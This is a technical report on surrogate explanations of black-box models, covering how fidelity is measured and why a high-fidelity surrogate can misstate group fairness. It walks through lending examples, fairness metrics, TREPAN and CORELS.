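# Fidelity of Surrogate Explanations and Its Trade-off with Fairness

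## Surrogate models and group fairness: the basics

In machine learning, a surrogate is a simple, readable model trained to reproduce the outputs of a complicated one in order to explain it. For example, a bank that scores loan applicants with several hundred decision trees might give an inspector a single short tree that produces nearly the same answers. Researchers usually grade a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of cases on which it agrees with the original. Group fairness concerns whether a model treats groups of people, such as men and women, alike on some statistical measure. Using a surrogate to judge whether the original model is fair can be misleading, because the surrogate can agree with the model on most cases and still show a smaller gap between groups on that measure.

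### Black boxes and post-hoc explanation

A black box is a model whose outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot see or cannot follow. Some models are kept secret. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, which scores an offender's risk of committing another crime and whose formula is its vendor's trade secret. Others are too large to understand. The owner of a large neural network can print out every number in it and still not know why it refused a particular applicant.

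One remedy is to use a readable model from the start. The other is to keep the black box and explain it afterwards, or "post-hoc". Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, repeat the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's advice that high-stakes decisions should rest on readable models wherever possible. They also accept that complex models often predict better, and that a single decision tree can rarely compete with a large ensemble of trees on a difficult task. So companies keep their black boxes, and post-hoc explanation is still needed. The drawback is that people then read one model while a different one makes the decisions.

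### Making a surrogate

To build a surrogate model, someone runs a set of cases through the black box, records its outputs, and trains an interpretable model to predict them. The cases can be the black box's training data or a new dataset, according to course slides from the Politecnico di Torino (2024).

Fidelity does not depend on true outcomes. If the black box wrongly rejects an applicant who would have repaid, a faithful surrogate rejects her too. A surrogate therefore provides evidence about the model but no independent information about the applicants.

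Vidal and Ferry write the training problem in a general form. With $b$ for the black box and $s$ for a surrogate from some readable class $\mathcal{S}$, it is

$$\min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(s,b) + \lambda R(s).$$

$L$ measures how much the surrogate differs from the black box, $R$ measures how complex the surrogate is, and $\lambda$ sets how much fidelity the designer will give up for simplicity. Designers can also add constraints, such as a limit on the surrogate's unfairness.

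A surrogate can be built from the black box's predictions alone. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write surrogates for 32 models that predict death or disability after a stroke, using a tool that returned only the models' predictions. On average, these surrogates captured 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores on new patients, compared with 95.9% for a human analyst's simpler formulas. But the language model's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products of two variables, compared with 42 terms in the analyst's. Few people could hold a 128-term formula in their heads, which is why the objective includes $R$. According to Guidotti and colleagues, who call the approach a rough approximation, researchers generally measure readability by size, such as the depth of a tree or the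 number of conditions in a rule.

### How three readable models reach a decision

Common surrogates include decision trees, logistic regressions and rule lists. Suppose an applicant earns 38,000 a year and missed one payment in the past twelve months.

A *decision tree* is a branching series of tests. Suppose the first test is whether the applicant missed a payment. The tree then approves applicants who never missed one if they earn 20,000 or more, and applicants who did if they earn 45,000 or more. An applicant who missed a payment and earns less than 45,000 is refused. Every case follows exactly one path through the tree, and that path serves as the reason for the decision.

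A *logistic regression* adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability:

$$z = -3 + 0.1 \times \text{income in thousands} - 1.5 \times \text{missed payments}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $z = -3 + 3.8 - 1.5 = -0.7$, so $p$ is about 0.33. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model again refuses. Without the missed payment, $p$ would be about 0.69 and the model would approve. We can read directly from the weights that one missed payment lowers $z$ as much as a 15,000 drop in income.

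A *rule list* is a sequence of if-then rules with a default at the end, and the first rule that fits the case decides it:

```
IF income is below 20,000 THEN refuse
ELSE IF a payment was missed AND income is below 45,000 THEN refuse
ELSE approve
```

The second rule applies to this applicant. The list makes the same decision as the tree above for every possible applicant, although the two look different. Order matters in a rule list. Guidotti and colleagues warn that nobody can interpret a rule in the middle of a list without the rules before it, since it applies only to cases that the earlier rules did not match.

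### Global and local surrogates

A global surrogate covers all the cases that the black box handles, while a local surrogate covers only those near a single decision. LIME, a widely used local method, fits a small linear model around one case, and that model may be useless for an applicant with a very different profile.

A local surrogate may work well for someone who wants to know why a lender turned her down. It is much less useful to an auditor looking for discrimination, because a gap between groups is a property of a population. The auditor can compute approval rates among the cases near a single applicant, but those rates describe only people who resemble that applicant. From here on, this report deals mainly with global surrogates.

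### Four measures of group fairness

The running example is a lender with 1,000 applicants, 600 in group A and 400 in group B. Its black box approves 300 people in group A and 120 in group B. The approval rates are 0.50 and 0.30, so the parity gap, which is the difference between them, is 0.20.

Leaving group membership out of a model's inputs does not guarantee a small gap between groups. Guidotti and colleagues describe a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to screen applicants in the 1970s and 1980s. The program had no data on ethnicity, but it used surnames and places of birth in a way that lowered the chances of ethnic minorities. So an auditor who finds no mention of ethnicity in a surrogate has learned very little about how the model treats ethnic groups.

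Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) use four measures of unfairness in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*. In the table, $\hat{Y}=1$ stands for a positive decision (here, approval), $Y=1$ for a positive true outcome (here, that the person would repay) and $G$ for the group. A value of zero means that the groups are equal on that measure.

| Measure | Unfairness | Needs the true outcome? |
| --- | --- | --- |
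| Statistical parity | $\lvert P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)\rvert$ | No |
| Predictive equality | $\lvert P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=A) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=B)\rvert$ | Yes |
| Equal opportunity | $\lvert P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)\rvert$ | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Both of the two gaps above; as a single number, the larger one | Yes |

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, compares only approval rates across groups, so it measures unfairness by the parity gap. Predictive equality compares false positive rates, the approval rates among people who would not repay. Equal opportunity compares true positive rates, the approval rates among people who would repay. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced equal opportunity together with equalized odds, which requires both rates to match across groups.

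An example in *Fairness Metrics* (2020) has true positive rates of 0.7 and 0.4 in two groups and false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.4. The equal opportunity gap is 0.3 and the predictive equality gap is 0.2, so the model violates both conditions of equalized odds. The model is worse for the second group than these gaps suggest, because its decisions there are unrelated to the true outcome: members get a positive decision 40% of the time whether or not their true outcome is positive.

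The meaning of "positive" depends on the setting. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) applies predictive equality to pretrial detention, where a false positive is a defendant detained unnecessarily. For a lender, a false positive is a loan to someone who will not repay it.

The need for true outcomes is a serious practical obstacle. A lender does not know $Y$ when it makes a decision, and later learns it only for the people to whom it lent. It would have to estimate whether the 580 applicants refused by the black box would have repaid. Statistical parity does not require $Y$, and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends it where the recorded outcomes are flawed or biased. According to the same work, its main weakness is that it can mislead when the groups' outcomes really differ.

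A little algebra shows how. Write $r$ for the share of a group that would repay, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. The group's approval rate is then

$$\text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times r.$$

If two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, their parity gap is $\lvert\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}\rvert \times \lvert r_A - r_B\rvert$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the groups' repayment rates. A model that satisfies equalized odds exactly therefore still has a parity gap whenever the repayment rates differ and its decisions are correlated with repayment.

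The lender's approval counts could arise in two quite different situations, which cannot be distinguished from the counts alone. In the first, half of group A but only a quarter of group B would repay, and the black box approves 90% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would not, in both groups. That gives 270 + 30 = 300 approvals in group A and 90 + 30 = 120 in group B, so the parity gap is 0.20 and the equalized odds gap is zero. In the second, half of each group would repay. Group A's approvals are the same as before, but the 120 approvals in group B go to 110 of the 200 people who would repay and 10 of the 200 who would not. The parity gap is still 0.20, but people who would repay have a 90% chance of approval in group A and a 55% chance in group B, an equal opportunity gap of 0.35.

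Fairness measures also disagree on trained models. Aïvodji and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Its unfairness between men and women was 0.17 on statistical parity, 0.12 on equal opportunity and 0.06 on predictive equality. Calling a surrogate "fairer" than its black box therefore means little without naming the measure.

### The audit setting and fairwashing

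Suppose people affected by a company's black-box model ask for reasons for its decisions, and the company gives an auditor, who might work for a regulator or a court, a surrogate instead of the model. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) describes roughly this situation and calls the people whose outcomes the surrogate has to explain the "suing group".

Requests for reasons have legal force in some places. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on one of its judgments, describes a case in which a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable description of "the procedure and principles actually applied", and that handing over an algorithm was not enough. If the company claims the information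 is a trade secret, it must show it to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, adds a right to a clear explanation of significant decisions based on high-risk systems. The trade association Leaseurope notes that these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act's high-risk rules apply to stand-alone systems of this type from December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In the United States, a lender's stated reasons for refusing credit must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to the CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance.

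The word "actually" fits surrogates poorly. A surrogate is a second procedure that mostly gives the same results as the one the company applied, but it may use different factors to reach them.

How much this matters depends on what else the auditor can get. If she has the lender's log of decisions and each applicant's group, she can compute the parity gap of 0.20 without a surrogate. Querying the model also helps a great deal. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 clinical models, such as understating the risk for a subgroup of patients, and GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits using only queries. An auditor who has only the surrogate is in a far weaker position, because any gap she computes is the surrogate's and may differ from the model's.

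The company also chooses which explanation to send. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give the example of a lender who tells a rejected applicant that a higher income and two more years of work would have got her the loan. This is true, but the lender doesn't tell her that the model would also have approved her if she were a man. The example concerns a single decision, but Hinns and colleagues point out that the same freedom exists with surrogates, because there are often many with comparable fidelity and different levels of fairness.

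Fairwashing means presenting an unfair model as fair, here by explaining it with a surrogate that is fairer than the model itself. Aïvodji and colleagues introduced this use of the term in a 2019 paper, with a company in mind that does it deliberately because it fears an audit. But it is hard to tell from the surrogate alone whether anyone intended to mislead. A short tree trained in good faith may lack the tests through which the black box disadvantages group B, and it would still mislead an auditor.

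## How fidelity is defined and measured

A company that hands an auditor a surrogate may quote its fidelity as a reason to trust it. The simplest way to calculate fidelity is to count the cases on which the two models agree. For test cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a black box $b$ and a surrogate $s$,

$$\text{fidelity}(s,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,s(x_i) = b(x_i)\,],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. If a surrogate gives the same answer as the lender's black box for 930 of the 1,000 applicants, its fidelity is 93%.

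This definition goes back at least to the mid-1990s. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying a neural network. They defined the tree's fidelity as the percentage of test examples that it classifies the same way as the network. They used test examples because a large enough tree can reproduce every answer in its training data and still do badly on new cases.

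Measured fidelity is an estimate from a sample, so its precision depends on the number of test cases. A fidelity of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 randomly chosen cases, and more than 4 points with 100.

The formula gives every disagreement the same weight, so surrogates with the same fidelity can differ widely in fairness. In the example, 70 disagreements give a fidelity of 93% regardless of whom they affect. If all 70 are people in group B whom the black box refuses and the surrogate approves, the surrogate approves 190 of the 400 people in group B, and its parity gap is 0.025, compared with the black box's 0.20. If all 70 are instead people in group B whom the black box approves and the surrogate refuses, the surrogate's gap is 0.375.

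### Fidelity and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model's answer matches the true outcome, while fidelity does not depend on the true outcome. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) make the same distinction for scientific models, calling a model's match with real outcomes reliability and an explanation's match with the model faithfulness. They argue that even high scores on both do not guarantee insight into the phenomenon being modeled.

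When there are only two possible answers, fidelity limits how much the surrogate's accuracy can differ from the black box's. Wherever the two models disagree, exactly one is right, so their accuracies can differ by at most the share of cases on which they disagree. If a black box is 90% accurate and a surrogate has 95% fidelity, the surrogate's accuracy is between 85% and 95%.

A surrogate can correct some of the black box's mistakes. On one of Craven and Shavlik's datasets, about stretches of DNA called promoters, TREPAN's tree was correct in 87.6% of cases and agreed with the network in 85.7%. The network's own accuracy was 90.6%, which implies that the tree was right and the network wrong in a little under 6% of cases. These corrections are useful if the tree is going to replace the network, but they are a defect in an audit. If a lender's black box wrongly refuses reliable borrowers in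 group B and the surrogate approves them, the surrogate is more accurate than the black box, but an auditor relying on it would miss the wrongful refusals.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, looked at the difference between fidelity and accuracy in models that predict numbers. Label agreement is of little use there, because two models rarely give exactly the same number, so Eshbaugh measured fidelity by $R^2$:

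$$R^2(s,b) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(b(x_i) - s(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(b(x_i) - \bar{b}\big)^2}.$$

Here $\bar{b}$ is the black box's average output. A perfect copy scores 1, a surrogate that always predicts the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Replacing $b(x_i)$ with the true values turns the formula into a measure of predictive accuracy.

For each dataset, Eshbaugh trained a neural network, a linear surrogate that copies the network, and a linear model that learns directly from the true values. The first test used $y = x \sin x$ plus noise, a curve that no straight line fits. The network's $R^2$ against the true values was 0.98, while the surrogate's was about −0.01 against both the network and the true values, so its low fidelity to the network correctly indicated that it also predicted the true values poorly.

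The second dataset contained medical insurance costs:

| Model | $R^2$ against the network | $R^2$ against true costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 1 (by definition) | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on true costs | not reported | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The surrogate copied the network well but predicted costs worse than a linear model unrelated to the network. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage came from the behavior the surrogate missed, and that explaining a model is different from explaining the data.

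The distinction is sound, but the surrogate's score looks too far below the direct linear model's. The direct model has the smallest squared error of any linear model on the data used for fitting, so a linear surrogate cannot beat it there, and only the size of the shortfall is informative. For least-squares fits, the surrogate's squared error exceeds the direct model's by exactly the part of the network's error that a linear model could have predicted. As a share of the total variance in costs, that excess is 0.33 − 0.22 = 0.11, while the network's error is only 0.13. About 85% of the network's error would therefore have to be linearly predictable, and a linear correction would raise the network's $R^2$ from 0.87 to about 0.98. Scores on new data need not follow this identity exactly, but a surrogate score much closer to 0.78 would be easier to believe.

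Eshbaugh's third experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the models on only the middle 80% of the income distribution, then tested them on the middle and on both ends. The table gives the results from Eshbaugh's 2026 poster on the same work. Errors are root mean squared errors against true prices, so lower is better.

| Income range | Fidelity ($R^2$) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
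| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity collapsed only at the low-income end. At the high-income end it was slightly better than in the middle, although the training data contained no such homes. But the network's predictions were much worse at the high-income end than in the middle. The network predicted better than the surrogate in the middle and worse than it at the high-income end, even though the two fidelity scores were nearly identical (0.651 and 0.675).

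Eshbaugh attributes the collapse at the low end to the network's nonlinear behavior in that range. But $R^2$ divides the surrogate's error by the spread of the network's outputs, so it could also have fallen because the network gives similar prices to all the homes in a narrow slice of the data. The published figures do not distinguish between these causes.

### Scores, classes and chance

Researchers use the word "fidelity" for many other calculations. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 papers proposing ways to evaluate explanations and sorted these into 41 groups. Thirty-four of the papers compare a surrogate's outputs with the black box's, using measures such as accuracy, squared error and correlation. Only three compare the reasons behind the outputs, for example by checking whether the same features matter most in both models. Dembinsky and colleagues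 found no universally accepted way to quantify fidelity. Similarly, for explanations that describe a model through human-readable concepts, Kumar (2026) reports in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* that each new method comes with its own measure and that nobody compares the measures with each other.

Many black boxes produce a probability and turn it into a decision with a cut-off. Label agreement compares only the decisions. With a cut-off of 0.5, a black box score of 0.99 and a surrogate score of 0.51 count as agreement, while scores of 0.51 and 0.49 count as disagreement. $R^2$ and the average error in the probability avoid this problem because they compare the scores themselves. The 97.6% that Liu and Yang reported for surrogates of stroke models was a score-based measure, so it is not comparable with a label agreement of 97.6%.

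Score-based measures have the opposite weakness, because they treat an error near the cut-off as small even when it reverses a decision. Suppose the black box gives a score of 0.49 to each of the 70 extra people in group B whom the surrogate approves in the earlier example, the surrogate gives them 0.51, and the two models' scores are identical for everyone else. The average error is only 0.0014, but the parity gap falls from 0.20 to 0.025. An auditor who cares about decisions therefore needs to measure how often the two models' decisions agree.

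Correlation is an even looser measure of fidelity. If a surrogate adds 10 percentage points to every risk that the black box predicts, the correlation between them is 1, even though the two models may place many people on opposite sides of a cut-off.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a similar limitation. It is the probability that the surrogate gives a higher score to a randomly chosen applicant whom the black box approves than to a randomly chosen one whom it refuses, with ties counting as half. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a surrogate can have an AUROC of 1 and still approve twice as many people as the black box.

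Another option is to compute fidelity separately for each of the black box's answers:

$$F_{\text{approved}} = P(s=1 \mid b=1), \qquad F_{\text{refused}} = P(s=0 \mid b=0).$$

According to Dembinsky and colleagues, some researchers measure fidelity separately for each of the black box's answers when one answer is much more common than the other. This shows whether a surrogate has ignored the rare answer. It also shows in which direction the surrogate errs, which overall agreement does not. However, the rare class may contain few cases. If the black box approves only 20 people in the test data, each of them changes $F_{\text{approved}}$, the fidelity on approved cases, by 5 percentage points.

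The $F_1$ score is another measure of fidelity. It combines precision, the share of the surrogate's approvals that the black box also approves, with recall, the share of the black box's approvals that the surrogate reproduces. The score depends on which answer counts as positive. If a black box approves 95% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has an $F_1$ of 0.97 when approval counts as positive and 0 when refusal does.

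Chance-corrected agreement addresses the same problem with one number. Two models that both refuse most people will often agree even if their decisions are unrelated. If $a_b$ and $a_s$ are the approval rates of the black box and the surrogate, the agreement to expect from unrelated decisions is

$$E = a_b a_s + (1-a_b)(1-a_s),$$

and Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction, is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{fidelity} - E}{1 - E}.$$

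Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Like overall fidelity, it does not show who is misclassified. A low kappa can also be hard to interpret, since it can come from many disagreements or from a few about a rare decision.

### The choice of cases

All of these measures also depend on the choice of test cases. Dembinsky and colleagues point to a risk of circularity. Designers often train surrogates to maximize the same score they later report, and a score may stop being a reliable test once someone optimizes for it. Testing on new cases helps, provided they resemble the cases that matter.

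In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) describe a typical way to test local surrogates. They make many slightly altered copies of a case, run the surrogate and the original model on the copies, and compute $R^2$. They repeat this for every case in a dataset and average the scores.

Average local fidelity can be high even when no single readable model describes the black box well, because each case has its own surrogate. It also depends on how much the altered copies of a case may differ from the original. Almost any smooth function is close to linear over a small enough region, so a designer can often raise local fidelity by shrinking the neighborhood.

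Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, connect the local and global views. They start with hundreds of local models and select a few, sometimes only five, that together imitate the black box. Besides the average error, they report coverage, the share of cases for which at least one selected model comes within a chosen tolerance of the black box's output. A few cases can have very large errors even when the average is low. Coverage shows how many cases miss the tolerance, but not by how much, and loosening the tolerance never lowers it. Coverage is also generous because it scores each case by the best model in the set, which can't be identified without the black box's output.

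The altered copies used in local methods are artificial and may not resemble real people. TREPAN also creates additional training cases, drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the data. In lending, this could produce a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years of work experience. Craven and Shavlik used these artificial cases to build their trees but measured fidelity on real test examples. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) applies a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, which can show how far LIME's artificial cases are from the data.

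Auditors can use artificial cases to test how the black box treats rare combinations of features and what happens when only one feature changes. But fidelity on artificial cases is weak evidence that a surrogate reproduces the parity gap among real applicants.

Real test cases can become outdated too. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) reports an experiment that changed the correlations between features and measured how much fidelity fell, using a five-layer neural network and 5,000 artificial cases. Fidelity fell by less than 10% for ROPE, the researchers' own method, and by more for LIME and two other common methods. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so these percentages probably do not carry over to real lending or medical models. But they show that some explanations of the same network can keep their fidelity better than others when the population changes.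 A lender that measured fidelity on last year's applicants should measure it again if this year's applicants differ.

An overall fidelity figure can also conceal differences within a single population. MIT's *In bias we trust?* reports that fidelity can be lower for some subgroups than for others.

### The constant-answer test

Dembinsky and colleagues observe that few measures have a clear threshold for a good explanation. They recommend comparing an explanation's score with the score of a naive or random explanation. The simplest naive surrogate predicts the same outcome for everyone.

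Suppose a different lender also has 600 applicants in group A and 400 in group B, but approves only 50 of the 1,000. A surrogate that refuses everyone agrees with the black box on the other 950, so its fidelity is 95%. It also has no gap on any of the four fairness measures, because its approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are all zero in both groups.

This is true however the black box distributes its 50 approvals. If all of them go to group A, the black box approves 8.3% of group A and nobody in group B, but the surrogate still has 95% fidelity and no gap between the groups. Someone who saw only the fidelity and fairness figures would miss the problem, though it would be obvious to anyone who read the surrogate, because it refuses everyone.

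For the lender in the running example, which approves 420 of its 1,000 applicants, the same surrogate has a fidelity of only 58%. In general, if a black box approves a share $a$ of applicants, the better of the two constant surrogates has a fidelity of

$$B = \max(a,\, 1-a).$$

The table compares the refuse-everyone surrogate with one that approves some applicants. At the stricter lender, the second surrogate approves 50 people, as many as the black box does, but only 25 of them are people the black box approves. It therefore wrongly approves 25 people and wrongly refuses another 25, which gives it the same 95% fidelity as the refuse-everyone surrogate. AUROC is calculated here by using the surrogates' yes-or-no answers as scores.

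| Measure | Refuses everyone; black box approves 5% | Approves 25 of the right 50 people; black box approves 5% | Refuses everyone; black box approves 42% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label agreement | 95% | 95% | 58% |
| Fidelity on approved cases | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Fidelity on refused cases | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Label agreement is the only measure that does not distinguish the first two surrogates. Kappa and AUROC give the refuse-everyone surrogate the same score at both lenders because they have a constant baseline built in. $R^2$ also has this baseline, so it cannot exceed 0 for a constant surrogate.

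It is easy to add a baseline to label agreement. The share of the constant surrogate's disagreements that a better surrogate removes is

$$\frac{\text{fidelity} - B}{1 - B}.$$

A surrogate with 97% fidelity removes 93% of them if the black box approves 42% of applicants, but only 40% if it approves 5%.

Sometimes a more demanding baseline is available. *Petal-X* (2024) presents readable linear surrogates for SCORE2, a model of cardiovascular risk, and treats how to measure fidelity and what level is adequate as separate decisions. It uses correlation as the measure and judges the level by comparing the surrogates with existing graphical charts for SCORE2. A surrogate reached 0.964, slightly above a chart's 0.949, and the paper judges the surrogates adequate. Dembinsky and colleagues also recommend comparing surrogates with readable models trained directly on the data, as Eshbaugh did. If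 such a model agrees with the black box almost as often as the surrogate does, much of the surrogate's fidelity may only reflect patterns in the data that any reasonable model would find.

Beating a constant surrogate is easy and establishes nothing about fairness. The surrogate that approves 70 extra people in group B has a fidelity of 93% against a baseline of 58%, yet it reduces the parity gap from 0.20 to 0.025. Readers still need the baseline to judge whether a fidelity figure is high. A company that reports 95% fidelity should also report the black box's approval rate or the fidelity of a surrogate that gives everyone the same answer.

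## How closely trees, logistic regression and rule lists match a black box

A surrogate may match a black box poorly because no model of its type and size can express what the black box does. The remedy is then a larger or different surrogate. If the training method instead missed a better model of the same type and size, the remedy is a better search.

### What each type can express

The depth of a decision tree is the largest number of tests on any path through it. A tree of depth $d$ has at most $2^d$ leaves, where it gives its answers. Because an ordinary test looks at one feature, the tree sorts people into groups defined by ranges of feature values, such as "income between 20,000 and 45,000, no missed payments", and gives everyone in a group the same answer. The tree therefore matches a black box poorly when one feature can compensate for another in the black box's decisions.

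Suppose a black box approves applicants whose income and credit-history scores add up to more than 1. The two scores are independent, and each is spread evenly between 0 and 1. On a graph of the two scores, the approval boundary is a diagonal line, which a tree can follow only in steps. If the tree divides the income score into equal bands and tests the credit score once in each band, its decisions differ from the black box's for a share $1/(2L)$ of applicants, where $L$ is the number of leaves.

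| Depth | Leaves | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 75.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 93.8% |
| 4 | 16 | 96.9% |
| 7 | 128 | 99.6% |

Each extra level halves the disagreement but doubles the number of leaves.

A logistic regression copies this black box perfectly with two equal weights. But logistic regression is additive, so changing a feature changes the total $z$ by the same amount whatever the values of the other features. Suppose a different black box approves small loans with short terms and large loans with long terms, refuses the other two combinations, and receives all four equally often. A logistic regression on loan size and term can match at most three of the four, which limits its fidelity to 75%, while a tree of depth two can match all four.

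A logistic regression is additive, but it can still match some trees in which the threshold for one feature depends on another. The tree in the first section requires an income of 20,000 from applicants who never missed a payment and 45,000 from those who did. A logistic regression can reproduce every one of its decisions if a missed payment lowers $z$ as much as a 25,000 drop in income. For interactions that an additive model can't reproduce, the designer can add products of features, but this makes the model longer, since 25 features have 300 possible pairs.

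Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, note that every rule list is a decision tree and that every tree has an equivalent rule list. Aïvodji and colleagues describe a rule list as a comb-shaped tree, because each rule either gives an answer or passes the case to the next rule. Writing one rule for each leaf, with all the conditions on the path to it, turns a tree into a list. A full tree of depth four becomes up to 15 rules of four conditions each, plus a default. The limits on a rule list are therefore the number of rules and the number of conditions allowed in each.

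The order of the rules also affects fidelity. Suppose one rule approves homeowners and a later one refuses people with missed payments, and 60 of 1,000 applicants are homeowners with missed payments. Swapping the two rules can reverse the decision for all 60 and so change fidelity by up to 6 percentage points.

### TREPAN: growing a tree by querying a network

The TREPAN algorithm by Craven and Shavlik builds a tree as follows:

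1. Run the training examples through the neural network and replace their labels with the network's answers.
2. Choose the node of the tree whose expansion could raise fidelity most.
3. Choose a test for that node, using real examples and additional artificial ones that the network labels.
4. For each new branch, decide whether it should stay a leaf.
5. Go back to step 2, until there are no nodes left to expand or the tree reaches its size limit.

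For step 2, TREPAN gives each node $n$ the score

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)),$$

where reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those cases. The score is thus the share of all cases that arrive at this node and get the wrong answer there. If 40% of cases reach one node and the tree matches the network on 90% of them, its score is 0.040. A node with a reach of 10% and a fidelity of 55% scores 0.045, so TREPAN expands it first.

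This rule makes sense for raising overall fidelity, but it gives small groups low priority. A node that 3% of applicants reach scores 0.015 even if the tree is wrong about half of them. With a tight size limit, TREPAN may never split that node.

In ordinary tree algorithms, each split divides the data, so the lower splits depend on very few cases. One of Craven and Shavlik's datasets had 303 heart patients. With nine-tenths of them used for training, a node four levels down would contain about 17 on average. In step 3, TREPAN avoids this problem by generating as many artificial cases as it needs, all of which satisfy the tests on the path to the node. In these experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each split.

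TREPAN can also combine several conditions in an m-of-n test, which passes if at least $m$ of its $n$ conditions hold, for example at least two of "missed a payment", "earns less than 45,000" and "changed jobs this year". The algorithm starts from the best single-feature test, then repeatedly tries adding a condition, with or without raising $m$ by one, and keeps changes that separate the network's answers better. An ordinary tree needs 462 leaves to express "at least 5 of these 10 conditions", while TREPAN can express it in one node. But a node with ten conditions is harder to read than a node with one, so Craven and Shavlik counted conditions as well as nodes.

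TREPAN stops splitting a node if the network gives nearly all the cases that reach it the same answer. In the experiments, this required 95% confidence that at least 95% of those cases would get that answer. Trees were limited to 15 internal nodes (nodes with a test), the number in a full tree of depth four.

TREPAN's trees agreed with their networks on 94.1% of test cases for heart disease, 85.7% for promoters, 92.4% for protein-coding stretches of DNA and 95.9% for votes in the US Congress. The trees were small, averaging 9 to 12 internal nodes and 21 to 36 conditions. C4.5, a standard algorithm that learned from the true labels, produced a tree with 155 internal nodes on the protein-coding data. That tree was slightly less accurate than TREPAN's, which had 10.

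These figures are mainly of historical interest. The networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. Craven and Shavlik also tried a setting with no hidden units, which makes a network little more than a logistic regression. They reported no constant-answer baseline.

On the promoter problem, the tree averaged only 9.2 internal nodes, so in at least some runs it stopped growing before it reached the limit of 15. This may be because TREPAN draws each feature of its artificial cases separately. The network may assign nearly all of the resulting random DNA sequences to the same class, so a branch can look finished even though the network still assigns real sequences there to different classes.

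TREPAN is also greedy, meaning it never revises a split, so we can't tell from these results whether 85.7% was close to the best a tree of this size could do. According to Vidal and Ferry, several studies of ordinary prediction found that replacing greedy trees with optimal ones raised accuracy by a few percentage points.

### CORELS: finding the best rule list

For rule lists, an exact search can settle the question. CORELS, the algorithm of Angelino and colleagues, finds the list $d$ that minimizes

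$$R(d) = \ell(d) + \lambda K,$$

where $\ell$ is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, $K$ is the number of rules before the default, and $\lambda$ is a penalty per rule. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to correct more than 1% of cases to pay for itself. Angelino and colleagues trained their lists on true outcomes. Vidal and Ferry point out that one can use the same methods to build surrogates by substituting the black box's answers, in which case $\ell$ is simply one minus the fidelity on the training cases.

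CORELS needs yes-or-no features and a set of candidate conditions collected in advance, such as "missed a payment and earns less than 45,000". It selects and orders conditions from this set, and each rule gives the majority answer among the cases it catches. Even with the answers fixed this way, 100 candidate conditions allow more than nine billion lists of up to five rules.

CORELS avoids checking them all through branch and bound. The search starts with an empty list and extends it one rule at a time. The rules chosen so far are called the prefix. Later rules never see the cases that the prefix has already decided, so they cannot correct its mistakes, and each of them adds to the penalty. No list that starts with a given prefix can therefore score below

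$$b = \text{share of all cases the prefix gets wrong} + \lambda K.$$

If $b$ is no better than the score of the best list found so far, CORELS discards the prefix and every list that starts with it.

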